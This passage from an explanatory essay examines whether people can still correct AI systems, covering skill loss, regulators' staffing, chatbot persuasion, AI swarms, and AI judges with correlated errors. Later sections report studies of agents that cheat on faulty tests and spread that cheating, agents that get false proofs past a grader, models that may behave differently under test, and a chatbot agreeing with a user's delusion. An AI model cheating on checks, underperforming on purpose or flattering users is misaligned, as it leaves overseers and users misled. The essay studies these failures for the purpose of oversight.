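The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. (Shen and Tamkin call this 17%, but it is closer to 15%.) They were not significantly faster on average either. The widest gap was in debugging, the skill of finding and explaining faults. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the developers without AI made more mistakes and had to fix them. The typical developer without AI hit three errors, compared with one for the typical developer with it.

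Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the AI group and sorted its members by how they had used the assistant.

| How they used AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
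| Had AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Started with questions, then handed everything over | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had AI find and fix faults repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

These groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so the ones who asked good questions may have been better learners anyway. Still, the table suggests that people can use AI and still learn. Those who asked only about concepts took just two and a half minutes longer than those who had AI write everything.

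Shen and Tamkin's study covered only an hour's work with one library, so it provides little evidence about effects over a career. They expect the effect could be larger with today's coding agents, which do whole tasks with hardly any human input. Their early pilots also suggest that it may be hard to keep people practising without AI. In the first pilot, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the next, about a quarter still did so after an explicit warning.

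Developers surveyed for *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) said that with AI they read less documentation, stepped through code less and more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do. But they reported practically no change in how much they found and fixed bugs.

Nobody yet knows whether this is producing a less skilled generation. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why it is hard to find out. AI companies can see millions of people using skills they already have, but not whether people are forming new ones. Controlled experiments can measure learning, but only in small groups. According to the paper, current evidence does not prove that AI is eroding learning at scale.

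### Fewer graduate students in technical subjects

Fewer people are also starting advanced training. Quinn (2026) reports in *New, Full-Time Enrollees in Science, Health Grad Programs Dropped 10% Last Year* that the number of new full-time graduate students in US science, engineering and health fell by about 10% from 2024 to 2025. The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master's Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) reports a sharp decline in master's students across all subjects in autumn 2026. The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) shows total undergraduate enrolment rising by 0.6%, so students were not avoiding college in general.

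AI is probably only part of the explanation. The EDU Ledger links the enrolment changes to uncertainty about AI in technology fields, but also to costs and to limits on federal loans for graduate students.

Any effect on the people who do the correcting would take years to appear. Someone who starts a master's degree in 2026 will usually finish by 2028 and need several more years to become an engineer who can take a complex system apart. Until then, a weak job market could even help governments hire, because graduates whom technology companies reject may apply to a regulator instead. Once a shortage of senior people appeared, it would take years to fix.

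### Staff, money and pay at public bodies

At the start of 2023, governments had almost nobody who could test an advanced AI model. That year Britain set up a taskforce with an initial £100 million, and it grew into the AI Security Institute. The institute recruited Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to help lead its research. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff, and by December of that year it had tested over 30 models. This is one of the clearest cases of government competence growing in response to AI, and it happened before AI had harmed most people.

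The American and European bodies started from a weaker position. In 2024, Congress allowed up to $10 million for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, then called the AI Safety Institute. The EU AI Office had about 125 staff in 2025, including lawyers, policy officials and people whose job was to promote AI, and only one of its units was devoted to AI safety. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic each employed thousands of people.

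Pay is a bigger obstacle than headcount. In 2025, the British institute advertised salaries of £145,000, or about $190,000, for its most senior technical staff. Most US federal employees could earn no more than $195,200. Anthropic was advertising research engineering jobs starting above $300,000, excluding shares, so someone who left one for government could give up more than $100,000 a year. Governments showed much more interest in testing AI during 2026, and their staffing and pay may have improved since.

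A regulator doesn't need to match the pay or staffing of the companies it examines. Tax inspectors earn less than the accountants they investigate, and there are far fewer of them, yet they catch a lot of evasion. Some people will also accept lower pay to do public service or to see every company's models. The pay gap probably does the most damage after a few years, when the regulator has trained people well enough that companies want to hire them.

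Political decisions can remove expertise from government faster than the job market does. In March 2025 the Trump administration abruptly closed 18F, a team of technologists that helped federal agencies build and buy software. That December the administration announced a new Tech Force of about 1,000 technologists, mostly early in their careers, who would serve for around two years. The government may end up with more technical staff, but many will leave just as they come to understand their agencies.

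Competent experts and regulators also need data to examine. Anthropic acknowledges that outside researchers studying how people use AI must rely on analyses that the labs choose to publish, or on public datasets that may be unrepresentative. It let three outside institutions run their own studies of Claude usage in 2026. This is useful, but a public body that depends on such invitations can lose access, however competent its staff are.

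### Users who hand over their judgment

Voters, jurors and benefit claimants need judgment too, and many of them now discuss their decisions with chatbots. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain, Douglas, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service.

Researchers looked for conversations with Claude that could lead people to believe something false, let AI make their moral judgments, or let it make personal decisions that should reflect their own values. In one pattern, users repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic partner and appeared to send Claude's words unchanged.

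Severe cases were rare. Anthropic reports them in about 1 in 2,100 conversations for moral judgments and 1 in 6,000 for decisions and actions. The most common severe problem, at 1 in 1,300, was a risk of distorted beliefs, for example when Claude agreed with a user's delusion. Mild cases of each kind occurred in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations.

Risk varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with about 5% each for society and culture and for health. The figure was below 1% for software development, which made up roughly 40% of all conversations.

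These rates do not show that the public has stopped thinking for itself. They also do not rule out a slower decline, because Sharma and colleagues saw only single conversations and could not follow anyone over time. Another Claude model rated the conversations. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of the human rating, but this agreement is weaker than it sounds because the scale had only four levels.

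The most worrying result is that, among conversations users chose to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk got more approval than average. A company that trained its AI on such ratings could make it more likely to encourage people to defer, without any complaints to reveal the problem.

### Skills people can afford to lose

Sharma and colleagues argue that losing a skill is not always disempowering. A sailor who forgets how to navigate by the stars but gains GPS can still get where they want to go. By the same reasoning, a caseworker who no longer does arithmetic by hand has not lost a skill that matters to claimants.

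The US Naval Academy stopped teaching celestial navigation in 2006 and brought it back in 2015, partly because an enemy might jam or hack GPS. The skill was useless on an ordinary day but still worth having in case GPS failed. Experts and regulators responsible for correcting errors are also concerned mostly with cases where the tool fails.

Aviation shows that mandatory practice can maintain skills that people rarely use. US pilots may not carry passengers unless they have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, and airline pilots must regularly use simulators to rehearse emergencies that most of them will never face in flight.

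The kind of practice matters as well. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and took away some of the automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand quite well, even if they seldom did so. They had more trouble keeping track of their position, deciding what to do next and recognising that an instrument had failed. If the same is true elsewhere, benefits office staff who had to type out a few decisions each month might still lose the judgment needed to make them.

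*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* proposes a rule for governments similar to the pilots' rule. People would have to deliberate over certain important decisions, even if AI could decide better, because the ability to deliberate declines without use. Airlines accept the cost of practice because a crash is visible and ruinous, but a ministry whose staff slowly stopped understanding its decisions would face no comparable pressure.

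AI can also help people learn, if someone designs it to. *Reshaping Undergraduate Computer Science Education in the Generative AI Era* (2026) describes an assistant that gave students hints instead of answers, which reduced the harm to their learning. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), researchers gave students AI-written code with deliberate faults. The students reported practising how to read, trace and repair programs, which is close to what a future inspector would do. Their reports are weaker evidence than a test, and students in a hurry may prefer an assistant that gives them the answer.

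### Judging work without doing it

People who correct errors often need to judge work they could not do themselves. The reviewers who found that 93% of Michigan's fraud determinations were wrong had to know the rules on unemployment benefits, but they did not have to write the software. People who have never performed a colonoscopy can tell that a growth was missed when the patient later develops cancer. If results are quick and clear, the ability to judge work can survive quite well after most people have stopped doing it.

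Bad work is harder to correct when it looks good. *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026) reports an experiment in which novices built a course-enrolment app and researchers then planted a fault in how it handled data. The app still seemed to work under ideal conditions. Novices who had used AI without restriction mostly looked for the fault in the buttons and layout, because they had never had to learn how the code underneath worked.

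A checker who has lost skill can also make a system look better than it is. Suppose 10% of an office's automated decisions are wrong and an inspector reviews a sample of 500, which contains about 50 errors. An inspector who recognises 90% of the errors finds 45 and reports an error rate of 9%, while one who recognises only 30% finds 15 and reports 3%. A minister might cite the lower figure as a reason to employ fewer inspectors. The Polish figures are ambiguous in the same way, since a fall in detected adenomas could mean that doctors missed more of them or that patients had fewer.

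Most of today's inspectors learned by doing the work themselves, so their judgment can last for about the length of a career after AI takes over the work. After that, people would have to be trained on real cases to keep the skill alive. This need not cost much. An office that once had 1,000 caseworkers might keep 30 to decide a random sample of claims by hand, before seeing what the software had decided. Using AI to check AI would be cheaper still, but someone would still need to be able to tell whether the checker was right.

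Thirty good caseworkers could find a serious fault and explain it to a court, but they could not process everyone's claims while the supplier fixed the software.

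## Whether people can still act together

Companies that pay people to check their AI systems can face a collective-action problem. A rival that dismisses its checkers saves their wages and can charge lower prices. Both companies might prefer a rule that made everyone keep their checkers, but without such a rule, each gains by cutting its own, and both end up with less human control than they wanted.

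States face the same pressure from their rivals. Kulveit and colleagues point out that existing rules add to the pressure on companies, because an employer has to pay social security contributions and meet safety standards for each worker but faces few equivalent costs for AI. A government can change those rules for every company in its territory, but nobody has the same authority over governments.

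### Two countries and a limit on AI

Suppose two countries decide each year whether to limit how many decisions their officials and companies delegate to AI. The payoffs below are invented and represent how well each country does that year.

| | B keeps the limit | B drops the limit |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the limit** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 1, B gets 8 |
| **A drops the limit** | A gets 8, B gets 1 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

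A and B each get 2 points more by dropping their limit, whatever the other does. Both therefore drop their limits and get 3, although they could have had 6.

Repetition can change this, as Davidson hopes it will in bargaining among leaders. Suppose each country threatens to abandon its limit permanently if the other cheats. Cheating brings 8 points for one year and 3 a year afterwards, instead of 6 every year. If d is how much a government values next year compared with this one, keeping the limit is worth 6/(1 − d) and cheating is worth 8 + 3d/(1 − d). The limit holds if d is at least 0.4. A government that expects to lose the next election may value the future less than that.

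The threat also depends on monitoring. If cheating goes unnoticed for k years, the cheater collects 8 points a year during that time, and the limit holds only if d to the power of k is at least 0.4. A government with a d of 0.8 would keep its word if the other side could catch it within four years, but not if it took five. Delegation to AI could easily stay hidden that long, because a minister who signs whatever the software recommends looks much like one who makes the decision.

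Penalties can work even in a single year, because a fine of more than 2 points makes keeping to the limit the better choice whatever the other country does. If inspectors catch only a quarter of the cheating, the fine has to be more than 8 points. A court can impose such a fine on a company. Between countries, the penalty might be a tariff, which also hurts the country that imposes it.

### When holding back costs more

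Kulveit and colleagues warn that limits on AI often sacrifice value, and the more they sacrifice, the more reason people have to get around them. In the example, if better AI raises the payoff from 8 to 10 for a country that drops the limit alone, the fine has to be more than 4, and the government with a d of 0.8 will cheat unless the other side can catch it within two years. Both countries still prefer a world with limits to one without them.

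A country that keeps its limit may also lose its ability to retaliate. For example, a few years without a limit might give A such a lead that it would get 7 points a year even after B dropped its limit too. B's threat to drop its limit would then not deter A, because A would get only 6 points a year by keeping its own. Kulveit and colleagues worry that the most powerful economies could end up in the countries whose people have the least influence. They expect limits to serve "mostly as stopgaps" and think the success of limits depends on international coordination.

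The example treats each country as a single person, but a government might do better by needing its citizens less, even if the citizens do worse. It would then drop the limit whatever the other country did, and its citizens would have to force it to change course. They also face a collective-action problem, because anyone who stays at home benefits from a successful protest without taking the risk. To overcome it, they need to agree roughly on what is wrong and expect others to join them, and AI could make both harder.

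### Chatbots that change political opinions

Chatbots can shift people's political views by a surprising amount in a few minutes. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models for an average of nine minutes. The model argued for a position on one of 707 political issues, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after.

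The typical set-up moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move it by an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, 36–42% of the effect remained.

The models persuaded people mostly by giving facts, or claims that sounded like facts. Models told to supply information and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models told only to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than a point.

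But one version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use information, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive set-ups, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. Telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the errors seem more likely to be a by-product of making so many claims than the reason people changed their minds.

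AI is also more persuasive than people who are skilled at persuasion. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues and paid them to prepare. AI still moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. When it had to write as slowly and briefly as a person, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it.

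Most of AI's effect wore off in the 2026 experiments, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, while the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. If a campaign got one voter in ten to have such a conversation, average opinion across the electorate would differ by about 0.2 points after that time. That estimate may be too high, because the participants were paid volunteers and few voters are likely to spend a quarter of an hour arguing about politics with a campaign's chatbot. A campaign that could reach the same people every week might do better, but neither set of experiments tested this.

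Persuasion also works for any side that uses it. In the 2025 study, training a small, freely available model to choose its most persuasive replies raised its effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as an earlier version of GPT-4o. A union or a tenants' group could afford that. The companies behind the strongest models would still have an advantage, since they can decide which positions those models will argue for.

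Equal access to persuasive chatbots could still drive people apart. Suppose half the voters talk to a chatbot that favours a limit on AI and half to one that opposes it, and each chatbot moves its audience 9.4 points towards its position. Average opinion stays the same, but the two halves end up almost 19 points further apart, and a compromise that most voters would have accepted may no longer have a majority.

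### Crowds that may not be real

People can also fail to act together because they misjudge one another's willingness to act. Suppose a worker will strike only if she expects 60% of her colleagues to join. In fact 70% would, but fake accounts on the staff forum make it look like 40%, so she goes to work. If enough colleagues reason the same way, the strike fails even though no one has changed their mind about it.

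Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn about operations of this kind in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, which *Science* published in 2026. They define a swarm as a set of AI-controlled accounts that keep lasting identities, work towards a shared goal, adapt to how people react and need little human supervision. Such accounts could plant the same opinion in many communities at once, making it seem to have independent support everywhere. They could also harass a journalist or whistleblower into withdrawing from public life.

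The paper is a warning and doesn't measure any of these effects. It calls its routes to harm "conditional claims". Its main historical example, Russia's 2016 Twitter operation, had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, and 1% of users saw 70% of its content. Schroeder and colleagues think AI could remove the limits of cost and speed that held back human-run operations. That is plausible, but the posts would still have to reach people who might change their minds.

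Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) report in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* that by October 2026 there was still "no clear evidence" of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. They expect people to run such operations with AI's help first, using local specialists for judgment and AI for translation and volume. They cite one state-backed campaign that published more articles after it adopted AI, with no loss of credibility detected in a survey experiment.

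Defences against swarms could also hinder collective action. Genuine grassroots campaigns often appear suddenly, with many people posting similar complaints, and the 2025 paper acknowledges that they are hard to tell apart from malicious ones. If a city's software wrongly refused 5,000 benefit claims in a week, the claimants' posts might look a lot like a swarm. A platform that blocked those posts would keep the claimants from finding each other to bring a case together.

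### AI-made advertising in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns already use AI openly enough that researchers can count some of that use. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) cites the journalism institute Poynter for the $187 million figure, which is more than 3,000 times the 2024 total. About 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. This money paid for campaigns' own ads, on any topic, and is separate from the AI industry's spending on candidates.

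The Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group, tracked spending on AI-generated political ads during the campaign. It had found at least $19.7 million by late May, according to its release *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026), and just under $80 million on 164 ads by early September. By 11 October the total was more than $137 million on 220 videos, Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*. More than 70% of those videos did not disclose their use of AI. Ridout and Franz (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blame a patchwork of state laws.

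These totals are probably too low. Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) explains that the group looked for news reports, AI disclaimers and images that seemed artificial. This method would miss a convincing AI ad that had no label and no news coverage, so the true share without disclosure may be higher than 70%.

However, much of the money paid for ads that were not deceptive. The count includes ads that used AI in place of stock footage of a handshake, as well as deepfakes, which show people doing or saying things they never did. In Texas, Ken Paxton's Senate campaign ran an ad that showed his opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering an invented monologue about God and gender.

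We can't tell from spending figures whether any of this changed votes. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* cites growing evidence that such ads may backfire because Americans don't trust AI.

### Trust and common facts

Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that voters may be tempted to give up on knowing what is true and believe nothing. This would make mistakes harder to correct than a successful lie would. People who wrongly believe that a benefits office is working well can still change their minds when they see its error rate, but people who believe nothing would dismiss the error rate too.

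Nobody has yet shown that AI is having this effect across a society. The best measurements come from single conversations, and they suggest almost the opposite problem, that people believe too readily. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation with whether people felt it had lied to them (0.05, where 0 is no correlation and 1 is a perfect one). People's sense of having learned a lot was linked as strongly to false claims as to true ones. Hackenburg and colleagues add that labelling messages as AI-generated has not been found to make them less persuasive, which is discouraging for disclosure laws.

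The larger claims about trust remain conjecture. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that people who can't tell humans from machines online may retreat into private groups, where they would meet fewer people who disagree with them. They also think people might return to professional news organisations, which could give them some shared facts again. It will be hard to test these claims with polls, because trust in the media, science and government was already falling for other reasons. AI could even leave people better informed. Some models in the 2026 experiments were more accurate than the human persuaders, though others were far less accurate.

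### Grievances that cross party lines

People can act together without agreeing about much. A Gallup poll that Rogelberg cites found that 70% of Americans oppose building data centres in their area, including 75% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans. A protester in Sugarloaf Township, Pennsylvania, said the campaign there was invigorating because it brought together people who disagreed about many other things.

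Jedlička argues that a shared explanation of what is wrong can turn scattered complaints into a movement. Marx's account of industrial society gave workers a common identity and a goal, but it also gave their opponents something to organise against. The printing press let religious reformers reach a mass audience, and it plausibly contributed to the wars that followed. AI could likewise help people find allies and make them more willing to fight everyone else.

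The data-centre protests are encouraging, but the protesters faced an easier problem. A town that refuses a data centre keeps its land whatever neighbouring towns do, while a country that limits delegation to AI loses out unless other countries do the same. A majority as large as the one against data centres could probably make a government sign an agreement to limit AI, but the government would still need a way to check that the other signatories were complying.

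## When AI systems supply the evidence needed to correct AI

A government that wanted to check whether another country was keeping to a limit on AI would have millions of records to read, and would probably use AI to read them. A regulator testing a new model might also use AI, as might an auditor looking for wrongful refusals at a benefits office. These people may have the power and the will to correct problems, but they can correct only those the AI reports. If AI systems share a fault, the systems used to look for it may have it too.

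### Checking a source against itself

Epistemic circularity means relying on a source of belief to establish that the same source is reliable. The philosopher William Alston analysed it in *Epistemic Circularity* (1986), with sense perception as his main example. Suppose you see a goldfinch outside the window, and a friend wants to know whether to trust your eyes. The friend could look too, but would then be trusting eyesight. A camera wouldn't help, because someone has to look at the photograph. After many such checks, the friend might report that people's eyes were right 97% of the time, but every check would have depended on someone's senses.

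This is less blatant than assuming the conclusion. The entries are about goldfinches and trees, not the reliability of eyesight, but the friend assumes eyesight is reliable in accepting them.

Alston thought such a record could still justify trust in the senses. He held that someone who seems to see a tree is justified in believing it is there, without first proving that eyesight works, unless they have a good reason for doubt. If that is right, the friend can accept each entry, and the entries together support the conclusion. But the record could never persuade someone who really doubted the senses, because that person would reject the entries too. *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?*, a reply to Alston, argues that accepting such arguments has more serious drawbacks than he thought.

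Trust in AI is harder to justify than trust in eyesight, because people have good reasons to doubt AI. Suppose an AI auditor always overlooks a certain fault. If officials ask it to re-examine its last 100 audits, it will overlook the fault again and may report that all 100 were correct, just as a flawless auditor would.

People can also check AI without using AI. Alston called a source "basic" if every otherwise good argument for its reliability has to rely on it, and he thought sense perception was probably basic. AI is not, because a caseworker can read the file or phone the claimant. It would come close if there were so many files, or so few caseworkers, that nobody could learn anything about one AI system without using another.

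### AI systems that judge AI systems

Developers already use language models to judge which of two answers is better, then train other models on those judgments. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) describes this as an increasingly common way to supervise AI. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that it is common to have one language model monitor another, and that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. According to its *February 2026 progress report*, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI can do, uses automated monitors to catch models that cheat or deliberately underperform in its tests.

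When officials ask AI to summarise thousands of incident reports, or the research on a safety measure, they are less likely to look for a kind of failure that the summary understates. AI may also have helped write the research.

An official who distrusts one chatbot's advice can ask two others, but all three may be wrong in the same way. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes. Any two models' errors were highly correlated (0.74 to 0.82). This probably exaggerates how alike the models are, because an event that surprises everyone makes all forecasts wrong in the same direction. Still, agreement among the three would be weaker evidence than agreement among advisers who worked from different information.

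### What a second auditor adds

Suppose 100 of 1,000 AI systems are faulty. An AI auditor catches 80 of them and passes the other 20, along with all 900 sound systems. A system that passes therefore has a 2.2% chance (20 in 920) of being faulty.

A second auditor then examines those 920 systems, 20 of which are faulty. If it also misses 20% of faults, and its mistakes are independent of the first auditor's, it passes only 4 of the 20. If it misses exactly the same faults as the first, it passes all 20, and so would any further auditor that misses those faults.

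| Auditors | Faulty systems among those that pass | Chance that a system that passed is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| One | 20 of 920 | 2.2% |
| Two with unrelated errors | 4 of 904 | 0.4% |
| Two with an error correlation of 0.56 | 13 of 913 | 1.4% |
| Two that miss the same faults | 20 of 920 | 2.2% |

If two auditors each miss a share m of faults, and the correlation between their misses is r, the share that both miss is m² + r × m(1 − m). With m = 0.2 and r = 0.56, that is 13%. This figure is only an illustration, because Hossain and colleagues found the 0.56 correlation among three leading models on a different task.

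An auditor's results also don't show how many faults it misses. The auditor in the example fails 80 systems. It would also fail 80 if 160 of the 1,000 were faulty and it missed half of them, but then 80 of the 920 systems that passed, or 8.7%, would be faulty. An official who saw only the list of passes and failures could not tell these cases apart. A second auditor with the same blind spot would produce the same list, and the official might wrongly take the match as confirmation.

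### How often models make the same mistakes

Models share mistakes much more often than chance would explain. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On another set of questions, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some questions may have had one especially tempting wrong answer that would fool people too.

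Models from the same company were more alike, but buying from different companies did not eliminate shared mistakes. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they had different makers and designs.

When one model grades another, it tends to accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself, so the judges in the study overrated models weaker than themselves. They also underrated stronger models, because they marked right answers wrong when they would have answered incorrectly themselves. A regulator that uses an older model to test a newer one might therefore underestimate what the newer one can do.

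Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers who each used a randomly chosen model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the employers had ranked them at random. Some of the applicants rejected everywhere were probably poorly qualified, and some employers would have used the same model. But the result suggests that people wrongly rejected by one AI system cannot count on another to assess them independently.

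AI judges also seem to favour models that resemble them. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers to difficult questions without seeing the correct ones. In one case, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%. But on a multiple-choice version scored against known answers, the Llama model got 51% right and the small Qwen model 41%.

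Goel and colleagues found that all nine AI judges they tested gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for accuracy. Across 130 models, the more capable ones made mistakes more similar to one another's. These results come from multiple-choice tests and models that are now old, and they do not show that similarity caused the higher scores.

Newer models have the same problem. Hossain and colleagues asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but all three made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were unrelated. For n judges with an average error correlation of r, a standard formula gives the equivalent number of independent judges:

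n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

With n = 3 and r = 0.56, this is 1.4. Ten judges made from five smaller models were worth about 3.5.

Combining six leading models with five smaller ones raised the number to 3.8, because the two groups tended to make different mistakes. But the majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the majority vote of GPT, Claude and Grok. Someone choosing auditors may therefore have to accept slightly lower accuracy to make the auditors' agreement more informative.

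Building the auditor differently may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with AI models built specifically to make decisions, and found that both made errors in the same places. The study could not establish why, though disagreements among the human raters who supplied the correct answers may partly explain it.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

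AI systems that start with different weaknesses could also pick up each other's. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. Agents could pass it only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. When agents running one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's work, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat then cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

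Catching cheats did not stop cheating from spreading among agents. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, an excellent result by the usual auditing standards. But the rejected code stayed in the shared record, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw it cheated. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

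Claude Opus 5.5 resisted, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected. That number fell to 12 after one warning from an honest agent and to 2 after a second. A new agent that took over with only written notes from one that had seen an accepted cheat was only slightly more likely to cheat than usual (39% against 32%). Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems, so real teams may behave differently.

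In a test closer to ordinary work, described in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?* (2026), the engineer Daine Mawer planted an approved cheat in a software project and ran Anthropic's coding agent on it 200 times. The agent never copied the cheat, but it never removed it either, so anyone relying on those tests would still have been misled. In a real incident, however, misbehaviour seems to have spread among agents, though the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that the strength of the effect is unclear.

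These findings give institutions a reason to have AI auditors reach their verdicts without reading one another's work. Institutions should also move rejected work to a place where people can study it but other agents cannot see it.

### Models that outgrow their tests

METR's best-known measure of AI capability is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes about half the time. Calculating it requires knowing how long the tasks take people, which is harder to find out for longer tasks. In March 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the longest tasks were few and that many of their human times were estimates. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

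METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of that update that capabilities relevant to AI research "are getting harder to measure." *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026), suggests that researchers have a better estimate of how fast AI is improving than of how capable it is. Different assumptions about how long the tasks take humans changed the estimated speed of improvement by less than 10%, but a consistent error in those times could make the time horizons 2.3 times too high or too low. A model with a reported horizon of 20 hours might really have one as short as 9 hours or as long as 46.

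METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So for now, AI cannot take over designing its own tests, and METR could establish this because people judged the models' work.

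Independent evaluators also need permission to publish what they find. METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to avoid helping other AI developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* discloses the redactions and gives its main conclusions, but outsiders cannot check the reasoning behind them.

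### Evidence that people can check

Mathematical proof comes closest to removing the need to trust AI. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs, with a small core program that checks every step. The program rejects an invalid step whether an honest mathematician or a deceptive AI system wrote it. A city could ask for a proof that its benefits software follows the written rules, but the proof would not show that the rules were fair or that the information in each file was accurate.

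People also have to check that a proof establishes the claim they intended. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a test in which agents got false proofs past a grader built around Lean. One method was to change what a theorem's symbols meant, so that a hard problem became trivial. The weakness was in the grading system around the proof checker, and most users would have to rely on that kind of system too.

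When people can't prove that an AI system is reliable, they can look at its results. Alston considered the argument that the senses must be reliable because they let people predict and control events, but found it circular, since people use their senses to check whether a prediction came true. The same argument isn't circular for AI if people observe the outcome themselves. A claimant knows whether the money arrived, and a forecast eventually turns out to be right or wrong. But when an office refuses a valid claim, later events may never reveal the mistake.

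An institution can also test its auditor by planting faults. If officials slip 50 systems with known faults into the auditor's workload and it catches 40, the auditor probably misses between 11% and 33% of faults of that kind. With two auditors, officials can check whether both miss the same faults. If each misses 10 of the 50, about two faults should get past both when their errors are unrelated, but if both miss the same 10, the second auditor catches nothing that the first missed.

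Tests with planted faults reveal little about kinds of fault that nobody has thought to plant. A capable model might also recognise such a test and behave differently during it. METR raises a similar concern about its own evaluations.

People can find unexpected faults by examining a random sample of the systems that passed. In the earlier example, a sample of 100 would contain about two faulty systems if the auditor missed 20% of faults, and about nine in the case where it missed half. Skilled inspectors could usually tell the difference, but inspectors who had lost their skill might miss so many faults that the auditor seemed to work well. Inspectors should reach their own verdicts before seeing the auditor's.

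Hossain and colleagues likewise recommend using a small set of trusted answers to find out how accurate AI judges are and which mistakes they share. The people who supply those answers must be able to reach them without AI, or the check will itself depend on AI.

### Asking whether people are losing influence

Most of these checks need a correct answer to compare with the AI's. A question such as "Are people losing influence?" has none, because there is no agreed measure of influence.

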